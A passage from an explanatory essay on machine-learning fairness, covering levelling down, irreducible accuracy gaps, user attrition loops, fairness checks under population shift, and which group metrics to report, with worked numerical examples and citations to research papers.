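| Highest accuracy for the worst-off group | B | B |
| Priority to the worse off | B, if rare-group errors count at least about three times as much | B |

The four views agree on Model B once the rare group's share passes 13.8%. They disagree only when the group is smaller, which is also when poor accuracy for that group lowers the average least.

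Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, propose priority based on social position. They hold that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Whether a decline is disproportionate depends on whether one compares accuracy rates or numbers of errors. Moving from Model A to Model B raises accuracy by 25 points for the rare group and lowers it by only 4 for the common group, but if the rare group makes up 5% of cases, the move also adds about 25 errors per 1,000 cases overall.

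### The levelling-down objection

A developer can make accuracy equal without helping anyone. Suppose a developer deliberately spoils some of Model B's predictions for the common group, so that accuracy there falls from 92% to 85%. This closes the gap but leaves predictions for the rare group unchanged. If the rare group makes up 5% of cases, it also adds about 66 errors per 1,000 cases.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness methods do something similar. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients: it finds a smaller fraction of those who will develop the disease. To put numbers on their example, suppose recall is 70% for Black patients and 90% for white patients. The developer raises recall for Black patients to 80% by treating more borderline cases as high-risk, but this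 also causes more false alarms. If going further would cause too many, the developer can only close the gap by lowering recall for white patients to 80%. The system then misses ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets an equality requirement. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least sure of, in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, and in each case part of the improvement in equality came from worse results for the better-served group. Reports that give only the size of the gap between groups leave out this loss.

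*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees certain advertisements. The system reduced those differences, as the settlement measured them, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

One egalitarian reply is that equality is only one of the things egalitarians value, so they can call levelling down better in one respect and still worse overall. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he does not favour blinding anyone. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory should not count levelling down as an improvement in any respect. Developers do not need to settle this dispute, because both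 sides would reject the levelled-down cancer model.

Another reply is that taking away an advantage can help others when people compete for something scarce. If a university spends far more on men's sport than on women's and cannot afford to raise women's funding to match, some cuts to the men's budget are reasonable. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this but point out that accurate cancer screening is not scarce in the same way, since finding one patient's tumour does not prevent a doctor from finding another's.

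Levelling down can also put pressure on people with power. During a lawsuit to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples until the courts settled the law. Similarly, a developer could hold back an accurate model until it works for everyone, which would give the company a commercial reason to improve it. This tactic is deliberate and temporary, but Mittelstadt and colleagues believe most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional.

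They propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. For example, a health service might require recall of at least 80% for each group. Making results worse for one group never helps to meet such a requirement, so the developer does this only if it is necessary to help another group. In their test on census data, raising the minimum rate of favourable decisions increased women's rate until it matched men's, without lowering men's. Overall accuracy was usually lower than with ordinary equality methods at the same level of equality. These results are for the training data, so they don't show how well the method would work on new people.

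*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), which examines fairness methods under European Union discrimination law, notes that oversampling a minority may produce a model that is more accurate for the minority and equally accurate for everyone else. It also concludes that differences in predictive performance could count as discrimination under that law.

### When even the best model has a gap

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor can perform differently across groups. For each person, this predictor gives the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded features. Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways groups can differ, and optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them.

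Suppose a test sorts people into two categories, one with a 10% risk of a disease and one with a 60% risk, and that these risks are correct for both groups. The most accurate rule is to predict the disease only for people in the 60% category. The table gives the results for 100 people from each group.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 80 | 30 |
| People with a 60% risk | 20 | 70 |
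| People who have the disease | 20 | 45 |
| Correct predictions | 84 | 69 |
| Fraction of sick people found | 60% | 93% |
| Fraction of healthy people wrongly flagged | 10% | 51% |

The rare group's accuracy is 15 points lower because more of its members have a risk near 50%, where any prediction is often wrong. This is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense, so nobody can raise the rare group's accuracy using only this test. The table also shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead, since the rule finds a far larger share of the sick people in the rare group.

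Accuracy can differ between two groups even if the disease is equally common in both. Brian Hedden illustrates this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an example summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. In one group, half the coins have a 10% chance and half have a 90% chance. In the other, half have a 30% chance and half have a 70% chance. Half of each group gets heads, but the algorithm is right 90% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves.

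Lazar and Stone agree that the coin example involves no injustice, but they think it leaves out what makes real cases unfair. Nothing is at stake in the example, and neither group has a history of disadvantage. If the algorithm were used repeatedly to decide who received a benefit, its errors would start to look more unfair.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the whole population to match the rare group on a chosen characteristic, to check whether an accuracy gap has an innocent statistical explanation. In the disease example, the analyst would match the proportions of people at 10% and 60% risk. The reweighted population has an accuracy of 69%, the same as the rare group, so the difference in risk explains the whole gap. If the rare group's accuracy were 60%, the difference in risk would leave nine points unexplained, perhaps because the model fits the group badly.

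In experiments on US census data, differences in people's recorded features explained more of the accuracy gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted public insurance. For insurance, giving the model each person's race and ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, so some of the original errors were avoidable. But if a model fails to use helpful information in the same way for everyone, reweighting may remove the gap even though the avoidable errors remain.

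A gap that nobody can close may be regrettable without being unjust. Parfit quotes Rawls's view that if a situation "is unalterable", the question of justice does not arise. But even the best possible predictor is limited to the features somebody chose to record, and recording others might close the gap. The cause of the gap also matters, for example when a group's medical records are thin because its members have had poor access to care. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) explains that, on Lazar and Stone's account, a gap caused by social injustice creates a stronger duty to act than one with a morally neutral cause.

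A gap is therefore a reason to investigate what causes it and what reducing it would cost other people.

### Why equal scores do not prove fairness

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still serve one of them badly. If the best possible accuracy is 85% for the common group and 95% for the rare group, a model with 85% accuracy for both makes three times as many errors on the rare group as necessary.

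Groups with equal accuracy can also have different kinds of error. Suppose a cancer test makes ten errors per 100 patients in each of two groups. In the first group, eight are missed cancers and two are false alarms, and in the second the numbers are reversed. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed cancer does ten, the total harm per 100 patients is 82 units in the first group and 28 in the second.

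The harm an error causes depends on how people use the prediction. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two uses of face recognition. When police search a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When officials use the software to check that people are complying with visa conditions, a missed match can make it look as if someone has violated those conditions and perhaps lead to deportation.

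Even a favourable decision can be harmful. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) discusses a lending model that developers adjusted to narrow the gap in approval rates between groups from 17.4% to 1.46%. Approvals for Black applicants rose by 165%. Whether this helped them depends on how many could repay, since an unaffordable loan may leave a borrower worse off than a refusal.

Biased labels are harder to detect because the error is in the data used to check the model. Some health systems have used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient is. People with poor access to care cost less, so these systems underestimate their needs. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each group are ill, but the records show all 20 in the common group and only 12 in the rare one. A model that reproduces the records perfectly scores 100% accuracy for both groups, yet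 it misses 40% of the ill people in the rare group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can find such errors from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose.

A prediction can also be accurate only because of an injustice. Loi and colleagues compare one system that sends police to places with a history of crime to another that responds to crimes recorded by evenly spaced cameras. In a just society, camera footage would still be good evidence, but past crime locations would often be much weaker evidence because segregation and lack of investment helped concentrate crime in those places. Loi and colleagues therefore urge more caution in using the historical data to justify police action, even when the predictions are correct.

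### When badly served users leave

A rare group does not always grow until its errors become visible in the average. If the service is voluntary, its members may leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process in rounds. For each group,

users in the next round = current users × ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new users. The developer then trains a new model on data from the remaining and new users.

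Even without retraining, average accuracy can rise because users leave. Suppose Model A starts with 1,000 users from each group, 1,000 more join each group every round, and the fraction of each group that leaves each round equals the model's error rate for that group. Each group eventually settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate, which is 25,000 users for the common group and 2,500 for the rare one. The rare group's share falls from 50% to 9%, and average accuracy rises from 78% to 92.7%, even though accuracy within each group stays the same.

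Retraining can make the process worse, because each new model gives less weight to the shrinking group. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even if the groups start out equal. In one example, the model predicts a single number for everyone, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. When the groups are equal, the best prediction is 0, which is equally far from both answers. If one group happens to reach 51% of users, the best prediction moves slightly towards that group's answer, so more of its members stay. If the fraction who stay is e^(−R), the group's share rises to about 51.1% in the next round and continues to grow. The equal division is therefore unstable, and the model ends up more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other.

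Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups that began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. In most runs with ordinary training, the group that became the minority rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. They then tried a form of distributionally robust optimisation that gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses and needs no group labels. With this method, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

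Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the robust method with people. They built ten autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, five with ordinary training and five with the robust method, using different proportions of each dialect. A thousand online workers each used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user population would change. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the fraction of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. If those fractions persisted with the same number of new users, the group would settle at twice the size it would reach under ordinary training. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell only slightly.

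The experiment is evidence that a model's training can affect whether people want to keep using it, but nobody left a service. The workers were also copying tweets the researchers assigned, so they may not have reacted as speakers of the dialect would. Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

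The loop also requires that people can leave. Someone whose photograph is in a police database cannot withdraw it, even if the software makes mistakes. For services that people can stop using, a company would need to compare how often people in each group leave, or survey former users, to learn whether average accuracy is rising because the model improved or because the people it served worst left.

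## Does a fairness check made before deployment still hold when the population changes?

Developers often check a model for fairness before release by comparing its results for different groups. They run the check on people from the source population, but the model then makes predictions about people in the target population. Whether the check still holds there depends on how the two populations differ and which results the developers compared.

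### Three fairness criteria

Suppose a model flags patients who may have a disease, and the groups are women and men. Most checks use one of these criteria:

- Demographic parity holds if the model flags the same fraction of women as of men, whether or not they are sick.
- Equalised odds holds if the model finds the same fraction of sick women as of sick men (the true positive rate, or sensitivity) and wrongly flags the same fraction of healthy women as of healthy men (the false positive rate).
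- Predictive parity holds if the model's precision is the same for both groups, so that a flagged woman is as likely to be sick as a flagged man.

Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men have the disease, and the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for both groups. Among 1,000 women, it flags 160 of the 200 who are sick and 80 of the 800 who are healthy. It therefore flags 24% of women, and 67% of those it flags are sick. The figures for men are the same, so the model meets all three criteria.

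### When only the group shares change

If women go from 30% of patients to 60%, but the women and the men are otherwise like those in the source population, none of these figures changes, because each is a rate within one group. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* for a broad class of measures that compare groups without regard to their size. A fairness check can therefore remain valid even when a change in group shares lowers average accuracy.

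Rates for the whole population can still change. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show that a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall rate of positive predictions is the same for every possible mix of groups. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate falls from 76% to 60%.

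A change in the population can matter even to someone who cares only about rates within groups. Suppose the positive predictions are loan approvals, and the lender wants to keep approving 76% of applicants. As the second group grows, the lender has to lower the score that an applicant needs, which changes the approval and error rates in both groups. The rates within groups stay the same only if the lender keeps the same cut-off as well as the same model.

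A measured gap can also change by chance. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) trained one model on each of several datasets, then repeatedly drew 1,000 cases and recalculated the model's fairness, and the results varied widely. In the disease example, a sample of 500 women and 500 men contains only about 100 sick people of each sex. Even if the true positive rate is really 80% for both, the measured gap has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

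### When prevalence changes within a group

Suppose the disease becomes rarer among women, falling from 20% to 5%, but stays as common among men. The model still flags 80% of sick women and 10% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags 40 of the 50 who are sick and 95 of the 950 who are healthy.

| | Men, and women before the change | Women after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 5% |
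| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Fraction flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity do not. Accuracy for women has risen slightly, although seven in ten of the women the model flags are now healthy. If flagged patients then have a biopsy, most of the women who have one will not need it, and a check based on equalised odds or accuracy would not detect this problem.

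Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result. They assume that prevalence can change by a different amount in each group, but that people in the same group with the same true condition have the same distribution of features as before. The true positive rate depends only on a group's sick members and the false positive rate only on its healthy members, so neither changes. The other two criteria use figures that combine sick and healthy people:

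fraction flagged = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate,

precision = prevalence × true positive rate / fraction flagged.

The change in the fraction flagged equals the change in prevalence multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the example, this is 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points. If demographic parity held before, it holds afterwards only if the fraction flagged changes by the same amount in both groups. For a model that satisfies equalised odds and is better than chance, this means prevalence must change by the same number of points in each group.

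Precision is especially sensitive to changes in prevalence when the condition is rare. With the same two error rates, a five-point fall in prevalence lowers precision by 6 points if prevalence starts at 25%, but by 17 points if it starts at 10%.

Retraining cannot restore every criterion. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, and the model wrongly flags some healthy people, the precision formula implies that precision can be equal only when prevalence is equal. Once the disease is rarer among women, the developer must choose between equalised odds and predictive parity.

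In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in equalised odds stayed at about 0.03 however much prevalence changed, while the gap in demographic parity grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. These results confirm the algebra, but the simulations were designed to meet the assumption. The assumption is reasonable when an illness becomes more or less common but looks the same in the patients who have it. It would fail if, for example, a new screening campaign found milder cases, because the model might miss more of them.

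### Adjusting for a new prevalence

If the assumption holds, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. For each person, the developer multiplies the model's predicted odds by the ratio of the new odds of the disease in that person's group to the old odds. For women, the odds fell from 20:80 to 5:95, so the multiplier is about 0.21. A predicted risk of 50% for a woman becomes about 17%.

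The developer may not need new diagnoses to work out the new prevalence. If the model now flags 13.5% of women, rearranging the first formula above gives a prevalence of (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%. This calculation is accurate only if the error rates haven't changed. Suppose that a new laboratory machine has also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 15%. The model then flags 18.25% of women, and the developer would wrongly infer a prevalence of about 12% instead of 5%, and a precision of about 52% instead of 22%.

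Asiaee and Aryan use corrected probabilities to choose a separate cut-off for each group that restores demographic parity. They tested this on simulated data in which two groups swapped prevalences, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The new cut-offs reduced the gap in demographic parity from 0.106 to 0.020, but they lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the gap in equalised odds from 0.029 to about 0.15. Choosing new cut-offs without correcting the probabilities reduced the demographic parity gap almost as much, to 0.023.

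Separate cut-offs also require the developer to know each person's group at the time of prediction. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that laws or policies, such as the European Union's restrictions on sensitive personal data, may prevent this.

### When a checked group is itself a mixture

A check can also fail because the groups it compares are too broad. Suppose a model is 92% accurate for both women and men. Among women, it is 95% accurate for a subgroup that makes up 90% of them and 65% accurate for the other 10%. If those shares change to 60% and 40%, accuracy for women falls to 83%. The model is now nine points less accurate for women than for men, even though its accuracy within each subgroup is the same and women's share of the population may not have changed.

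A model that satisfies equalised odds can still have this problem. Suppose the model finds 85% of the sick women in the larger subgroup and 35% of those in the smaller one. If 10% of sick women belong to the smaller subgroup, the true positive rate for women is 80%, the same as for men in the earlier example. If 40% do, the rate falls to 65%.

A change in prevalence is also a change of mix, because it alters the proportions of sick and healthy women. Equalised odds withstands that change because it compares sick women with sick men and healthy women with healthy men. It does not withstand a change in the mix of subgroups among the sick women. In general, a criterion is safe from a change of mix if it compares the changing parts separately. A developer who knew about the two subgroups of women could check the model on each, and those results would still hold after the mix changed.

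### Guarantees made in advance

If developers can predict the range within which the population will change, they can check the model across that range before releasing it. Suppose the smaller subgroup will make up between 10% and 40% of women. Accuracy for women falls linearly as that share rises, from 92% at the low end to 83% at the high end. Someone who accepts a gap of at most five points should therefore reject the model, even though it passes today.

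Shifty, a family of algorithms that Giguere and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to provide such guarantees when the population's make-up changes. It trains candidate models on the original data and keeps only those that appear fair in the population where people will use them. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, set out to reproduce the work. They report the original claims that the fairness constraints hold with high confidence after the shift and that, with enough training data, meeting them does not reduce performance.

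Shifty selects among existing models, which limits how much it can achieve. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares it with a method that adjusts the training data to suit the target population before training a new model. Shifty had the advantage of being given the exact distribution of the test data. Both methods were fairer than a baseline that ignored the shift, but adjusting the training data gave fairer results than Shifty, with similar or higher accuracy.

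Chen, Raab and colleagues calculate how unfair an existing model could become, whether or not its developers designed it for a changing population. If only prevalence changes, their bound for demographic parity with two groups is

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|,

where B₁ and B₂ are the largest changes in prevalence that the analyst considers possible in each group, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the disease example, if prevalence could change by up to 15 points in either group, the bound is 0 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.21. The gap would reach 21 points if prevalence fell to 5% among women and rose to 35% among men. If it fell to 5% in both groups, there would be no gap at all.

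The bound is larger for a more accurate model. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would be 27 points. The better a model distinguishes sick people from healthy people, the more its flagging rate rises when more people are sick, so its demographic parity is more sensitive to a change in prevalence.

Chen, Raab and colleagues tested their bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with women and men as the groups. When they applied a model from 2014 to the same state in 2018, the main change was in the fraction of people earning that much. The bound correctly exceeded the actual increase in the gap, but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the features changed more than the fraction of high earners, and a different bound, for changes in features, was useful only for some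 cut-offs. The two bounds cannot simply be added together when both kinds of change occur.

Taturyan and colleagues train a model to keep its overall rate of positive predictions close to a chosen level, whatever each group's share of the population. They train 30 simple models on differently weighted versions of the data and combine their predictions. In one test, they trained on census data from California and evaluated the result in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method kept the rate closest to the chosen level. With two standard fairness methods, the rate fell below that level in states with larger shares of White residents. The rate under their method also varied somewhat, because the states differed in more than racial composition. On another income dataset, their method lost more accuracy than the others in reaching a small gap in demographic parity.

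A guarantee can also cover every population close enough to the original one. Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the largest fairness gap possible in any such population, but they hold the group shares and the prevalence in each group fixed. Their guarantee would therefore not cover the disease becoming rarer among women. It could cover a change in the makeup of the sick women or of the healthy women, but only if their features changed little enough.

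### Can a fairness constraint improve accuracy?

Enforcing a fairness criterion usually lowers a model's accuracy on the population it was trained for, but it can raise accuracy on a different one. Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study when it raises accuracy after group shares change.

In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan argue that when a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate on the target population, the improvement may have little to do with fairness. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the training data but 50% of the target population, so ordinary training gives it too little weight. A fairness constraint may push the model towards predictions that suit the group better, much as if the group's weight had risen to 30%. The constrained model can then be more accurate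 on the target population than the ordinary one, but the developer could have obtained that benefit by reweighting the training data. To measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy, one should therefore compare the constrained model with a reweighted one.

Because full reweighting relies heavily on a few examples, the best weight for that comparison is usually somewhere between the group's share of the training data and its share of the target population. Asiaee and Aryan derive the weight

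λ = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share,

where γ is between 0 and 1. It is larger when the group has few training examples or when the same model suits both groups. In practice, a developer can try several values and keep the one that gives the lowest error on validation data, weighted to match the target. In a simulation with 2,000 training cases and the shares above, the best weight was about 30%. It gave an average loss of 0.542, compared with 0.551 for ordinary training and 0.556 for full reweighting. These differences are small, since the loss varied by about 0.04 from run to run.

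Asiaee and Aryan also trained models to predict income from 1,000 census records, 5% of them from women, for a target population that was half women. A model constrained to satisfy demographic parity was 76.2% accurate, 1.4 points higher than ordinary training (74.8%) but 1.3 points lower than a reweighted model without the constraint (77.5%). The constraint's apparent gain in accuracy over ordinary training was therefore a loss compared with reweighting alone.

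The 74.8% figure is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which ordinary training on 1,000 records from the same dataset reached 82.3% even though only 1% of them came from women. In a larger experiment, with women making up 10% of the training data, reweighting raised accuracy only from 82.8% to 83.1%, and adding demographic parity lowered it to 78.5%. Using the ordinary model as the baseline would have put the accuracy lost to parity at 4.3 points instead of 4.6. The argument is sound, but the size of the error it corrects varies a good deal. The correction was larger for a model that predicts reoffending, where reweighting raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%.

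### Medical models moved to new patients

When a model is moved from one real site to another, the groups' shares of the population are rarely the only thing that changes. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, and counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on new cases from the same service, and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

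The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40, but a change in the sizes of the age groups alone cannot create a gap between them. Schrouff and colleagues found two other differences between the datasets. First, some conditions were more common in one dataset than the other, even among patients of the same age and sex. For example, women over 65 in the US data had more eczema and psoriasis, while those in Colombia had more actinic keratosis, a skin change caused by sun damage. Some conditions may be harder to recognise than others, so a change in the mix of conditions within an age group could alter the group's accuracy, as in the earlier example of the two subgroups of women. Second, the photographs differed between the datasets, even for patients with the same condition, age and sex.

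The size of the gap in Colombia is uncertain because some groups were small, with only 128 cases from women over 65. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model ten times, which shows how much the result varies between training runs, but not how much it would change with different patients.

Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days, using records from the first 24 hours. They used data on 17,641 patients from the general, surgical and trauma units of a Boston hospital group, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They also tested the model on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about seven points in both tests, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being among the age groups with lower accuracy in the general units to being among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac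 units.

Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The table gives the results before and after this adjustment.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in equalised odds | About 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gap in accuracy between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |

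The adjustment, fitted in the general units, almost eliminated the gap in equalised odds there but more than tripled it in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that the adjustment compensated for the model's weaknesses in the general units, while different age groups were at a disadvantage in the cardiac units. A similar adjustment for demographic parity also removed the gap in the general units but did not narrow it in the cardiac units.

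This is consistent with the proof that equalised odds withstands a change in prevalence alone, because more than prevalence had changed. Even among patients of the same age and sex, those in the cardiac units had different long-term illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the reason for admission affects almost everything in a patient's record, but the model did not have access to that reason. The 45-to-64 age group therefore contains a different mix of patients in a general unit than in a cardiac unit, but a check by age treats them as the same group.

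Most shifts in practice probably involve several kinds of change at once, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. Schrouff and colleagues note that a fairness correction made on the source population can be proven to carry over mostly when the shift is demographic, meaning that group shares change.

Amsterdam had the same problem with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. Developers reweighted the training data to reduce bias, but when the city measured bias again in a live pilot, the correction had not held. A pilot is a stronger test than old records because it includes the people the model will assess.

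Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will probably be used, and running the model there before it can affect anyone's care. Such a trial needs enough people with the condition in each group, as well as enough people overall. Schrouff and colleagues also recommend continuing to monitor the model after release.

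## Which metrics should be reported when the groups are known?

A developer who knows which groups matter should report the model's accuracy on each group, the number of test cases used to measure it, and the group's share of the population. The table compares seven ways to summarise a test. The last two columns give the results for Model A and Model B when the rare group makes up 5% of cases.

| Metric | What it answers | What it hides | Model A | Model B |
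|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often is the model right in a population like the test set? | Poor results for small groups | 94.2% | 91.65% |
| Accuracy by group | How often is it right for each group? | Differences within a group, and the kind of error | 96%, 60% | 92%, 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | How low could the average go if only the group shares changed? | Results for every other group | 60% | 85% |
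| Group-balanced accuracy | What would the average be if all groups were the same size? | One very weak group among many strong ones | 78% | 88.5% |
| Gap between groups | How far apart are the best and worst groups? | Whether both are good or both are bad | 36 points | 7 points |
| Average reweighted to expected shares (30% rare) | What will the average be after a particular change? | Poor results for groups that stay small, and errors in the forecast | 85.2% | 89.9% |
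| Shortfall from the best achievable result | How much better could the model be for each group? | Problems in the labels or features | At least 0 and 25 points | At least 4 and 0 points |

With each group's accuracy and share, a reader can calculate every other figure in the table except the shortfall. The average alone isn't enough to calculate the group accuracies, because many different pairs of accuracies give an average of 94.2%.

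The shortfall is the figure most relevant to fairness, because one group's outcomes may be harder to predict than another's. It is also the hardest to obtain, because nobody knows the best achievable accuracy. A developer can instead use the highest accuracy that any model has reached on the group. Model B is right on 85% of rare cases, so Model A's shortfall on those cases is at least 25 points. It could be larger, because a better model may exist. To look for one, the developer can train a separate model for each group, or give a single model each person's group as an extra input.

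### The average over a range of shares

With two groups, average accuracy is a straight line when plotted against the rare group's share. A developer can draw one line for each candidate model and shade the range of shares that seems plausible. If that range is 5% to 30%, the lines for Model A and Model B cross inside it, at 13.8%, so the better choice depends on the forecast share. If the range is 2% to 10%, Model A has the higher average throughout.

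The lines also need margins of error. If the test set contains 100 rare cases and 1,900 common ones, the 95% margin on Model A's average is about one point when the rare group's share is 5%, but nearly ten points when that share approaches 100%.

With more than two groups, the developer may know only that each share will fall between certain limits. The following steps find the mix with the lowest average accuracy:

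1. Give every group its smallest plausible share.
2. Give as much as possible of what is left to the group with the lowest accuracy, without exceeding its largest plausible share.
3. Do the same for the group with the next-lowest accuracy, and continue until the shares add up to 100%.

This works because moving people from a group with higher accuracy to one with lower accuracy always lowers the average, and by the end the limits allow no more such moves.

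| Accuracy on the group | Share today | Plausible range | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 60% | 40–70% | 40% |
| 90% | 25% | 15–35% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 5–20% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 2–15% | 15% |
| **Average accuracy** | **91.1%** | | **85.9%** |

Starting with the most accurate group instead gives the best mix, with an average of 93.1%. The developer can therefore report that average accuracy will be between about 86% and 93% for any plausible mix. This range is more informative than the worst-group accuracy of 60%, which would be the average only in the implausible case that everyone belonged to that group.

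Two models may have different worst mixes, so to find out how far one could fall behind the other, the developer should apply the same steps to the difference between their accuracies on each group. All these results assume that accuracy within each group stays the same, which was not true of the satellite images.

### Why worst-group accuracy is not enough

Yang and colleagues compared metrics across the models in SubpopBench and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision and poorer calibration. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision across labels, not groups. In a test for a rare disease, the label with the lowest precision is usually "sick".

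The trade-off comes partly from how the benchmark defines groups. For the task of predicting death from hospital notes, the four groups are women who died, women who survived, men who died and men who survived. Accuracy on the women who died is therefore the model's sensitivity for women. A model can increase it by predicting death more often, but this also produces more false alarms, which lower accuracy on the survivors. That loss does not affect worst-group accuracy unless one of the survivor groups becomes the worst group.

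The table shows results from the version of the benchmark in which the training methods had access to group labels. Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the worst-group accuracies shown are best cases. Calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Dataset and training method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | AUC | Calibration error |
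|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, ordinary | 18.7% | 63.1% | 0.853 | 2.1 |
| Hospital notes, group DRO | 72.6% | 25.7% | 0.850 | 22.2 |
| CheXpert X-rays, ordinary | 50.2% | 37.6% | 0.848 | 8.6 |
| CheXpert X-rays, group DRO | 74.5% | 28.3% | 0.860 | 21.1 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 69.1% | 60.7% | 0.910 | 12.9 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 0.955 | 9.1 |

On the hospital notes, group DRO almost quadrupled worst-group accuracy but left the AUC about the same. The model mostly predicted death more often, without getting better at ranking patients by their risk of death. On Waterbirds the AUC rose, so the model had become better at telling the birds apart. Precision rose along with worst-group accuracy, which shows that improving one does not have to lower the other. A jump in worst-group accuracy without a change in AUC is reason to suspect that the method has done little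 more than move the cut-off.

The published figures imply that about 94 of every 1,000 patients in the hospital notes died. The ordinary model would flag about 20 of them, along with about 15 patients who survived. The group DRO model would flag about 72 of those who died, along with about 220 who survived. If each flag led to an invasive procedure, a hospital might reasonably prefer the ordinary model, despite its far lower worst-group accuracy.

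(Yang and colleagues' main results, for methods without group labels, put ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on these notes at 80.4%. That is hard to reconcile with 18.7%, although the figures in the table are consistent with one another.)

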